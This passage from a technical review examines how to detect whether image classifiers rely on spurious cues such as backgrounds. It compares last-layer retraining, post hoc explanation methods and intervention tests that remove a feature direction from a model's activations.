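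| Shape 1, ground 3 | +4 | −4 | −2 |
| Shape 3, ground 1 | +4 | −4 | +2 |

The two models have the same activations and differ only in how they use them. SEIS, latent space G-EED and every other score computed from these activations must therefore be the same for both, even though only the first model classifies a cow on sand as a camel.

Kirichenko and colleagues made this comparison with real networks. They kept all the earlier layers fixed and trained a new final layer on a small set of images in which each combination of bird and background was equally common. On the standard version of Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 98.1 to 94.2. On CelebA, where gender is the spurious cue, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. Reliance on the cue fell sharply without any change in the representation, so no measurement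 of that representation could have detected the difference.

A model's preferences depend partly on the layers before the final one. Retraining only the final layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures raised its shape bias from 21 to 34 per cent. Training the whole network on those pictures raised it to 81 per cent.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images and examined why it works. They agree that it can raise worst-group accuracy, but found that the retrained model "remains susceptible to spurious correlations", so a higher score does not prove that the model has stopped using the cue.

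### Explanations and unknown shortcuts

An explanation would be most valuable if it revealed a shortcut that nobody suspected. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations can do this by planting cues in training images and confirming that the models relied on them. They examined attribution maps, explanations based on human concepts, and rankings of the training images that most affected a prediction. These methods were ineffective at detecting the cue when the user didn't know what it was, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps also pointed to a spurious cue in models that did not depend on one.

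*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. It compares explanations from models that do and don't use a spurious signal. This is a sensible test of whether an explanation contains the necessary information. However, an auditor usually has only one model, with no clean version to compare it to, and still has to notice the right detail.

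*Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) warns that the explanation of any single image may not reveal a shortcut, even when the model uses it consistently. It therefore summarises saliency maps by labelled region, such as sky or grass, across many images. Grouping similar maps also helps, but according to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026), a person still has to look at the groups to recognise the shortcut. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) argues that inspection relies on the cue being visible. Models can predict a patient's sex from a chest X-ray, for instance, although people can't see what in the image indicates it.

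Results are better when the tester plants the cue and knows what normal explanations look like. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) measures how much the image and the text each contribute to a classifier's prediction, and flags cases that differ from a reference set without shortcuts. Planting a marker in the image raised the image's average share from 39.6 to 74.9 per cent. The method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8 per cent of the text shortcuts, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81 per cent of the text shortcuts but wrongly flagged 4.4 per cent of clean cases on one dataset and 6.7 per cent on the other.

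The test pools were small, with at most 15 inputs per group, and included only shortcut cases in which the model demonstrably followed the cue. The flag shows only that the image had an unusually large influence, so a tester still has to find out which part of the image was responsible.

Researchers can also use a planted cue to test an explanation method before relying on it. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trains classifiers on data with four different rates of an artificial shortcut. As the rate rises, the classifiers rely less on real features and lose accuracy on images without the shortcut. A good explanation method should give the real features lower scores as the classifiers rely on them less. The correlation for each method is based on only four points, so it can be used to identify a method that fails badly but not to rank two reasonable ones.

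### Removing a feature and watching the prediction

Evidence of use requires an intervention. The tester removes or replaces a feature inside the model, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the prediction changes. For the cows and camels, the procedure could be:

1. Collect photographs of both animals on both backgrounds, in equal numbers. In ordinary photographs, a pattern that separates grass from sand would also separate cows from camels.
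2. Choose a layer and subtract its average activations for sand from those for grass. The result is a direction that represents the ground.
3. For each new photograph, set the activations' component along that direction to its average value, and let the model finish its calculation.
4. Repeat the test with random directions, making changes of the same size, to see how much damage any such change does.

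In the two-number example, removing the ground means setting its number to zero. The score for a cow on sand then rises from −2 to +1 in the first model, so the prediction changes from "camel" to "cow". In the second model, the score rises from +2 to +3, and the prediction stays "cow". This test distinguishes the two models, which no measurement of their activations could do.

If the prediction doesn't change after the edit, the model may have stored the same information elsewhere, so the tester should check whether a new classifier can still identify the background from the edited activations. If the prediction does change, the reason may be that the edit produced activations that no real photograph would produce. Copying the ground component from another photograph reduces this risk. If replacing the ground component of a cow on grass with that of a sandy scene changes the prediction to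 "camel", and random edits of the same size do not, the model is using the background.

For something as visible as grass, replacing the background in the photograph is simpler and doesn't require access to the model. Leinberger's thesis, *Evaluating the Robustness of Vision Foundation Models on an ImageNet Class-Subset* (2026), combined that approach with internal measurements, using computer-generated scenes in which the background can vary while the object stays the same. It reports that further training on labelled images often destroyed the invariance of pretrained models and gave them a strong bias towards the background.

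Internal interventions are more useful for cues that are hard to edit in an image, such as traces of compression or of a particular scanner. The tester still has to suspect the cue in advance, because step 1 requires images sorted by that cue.
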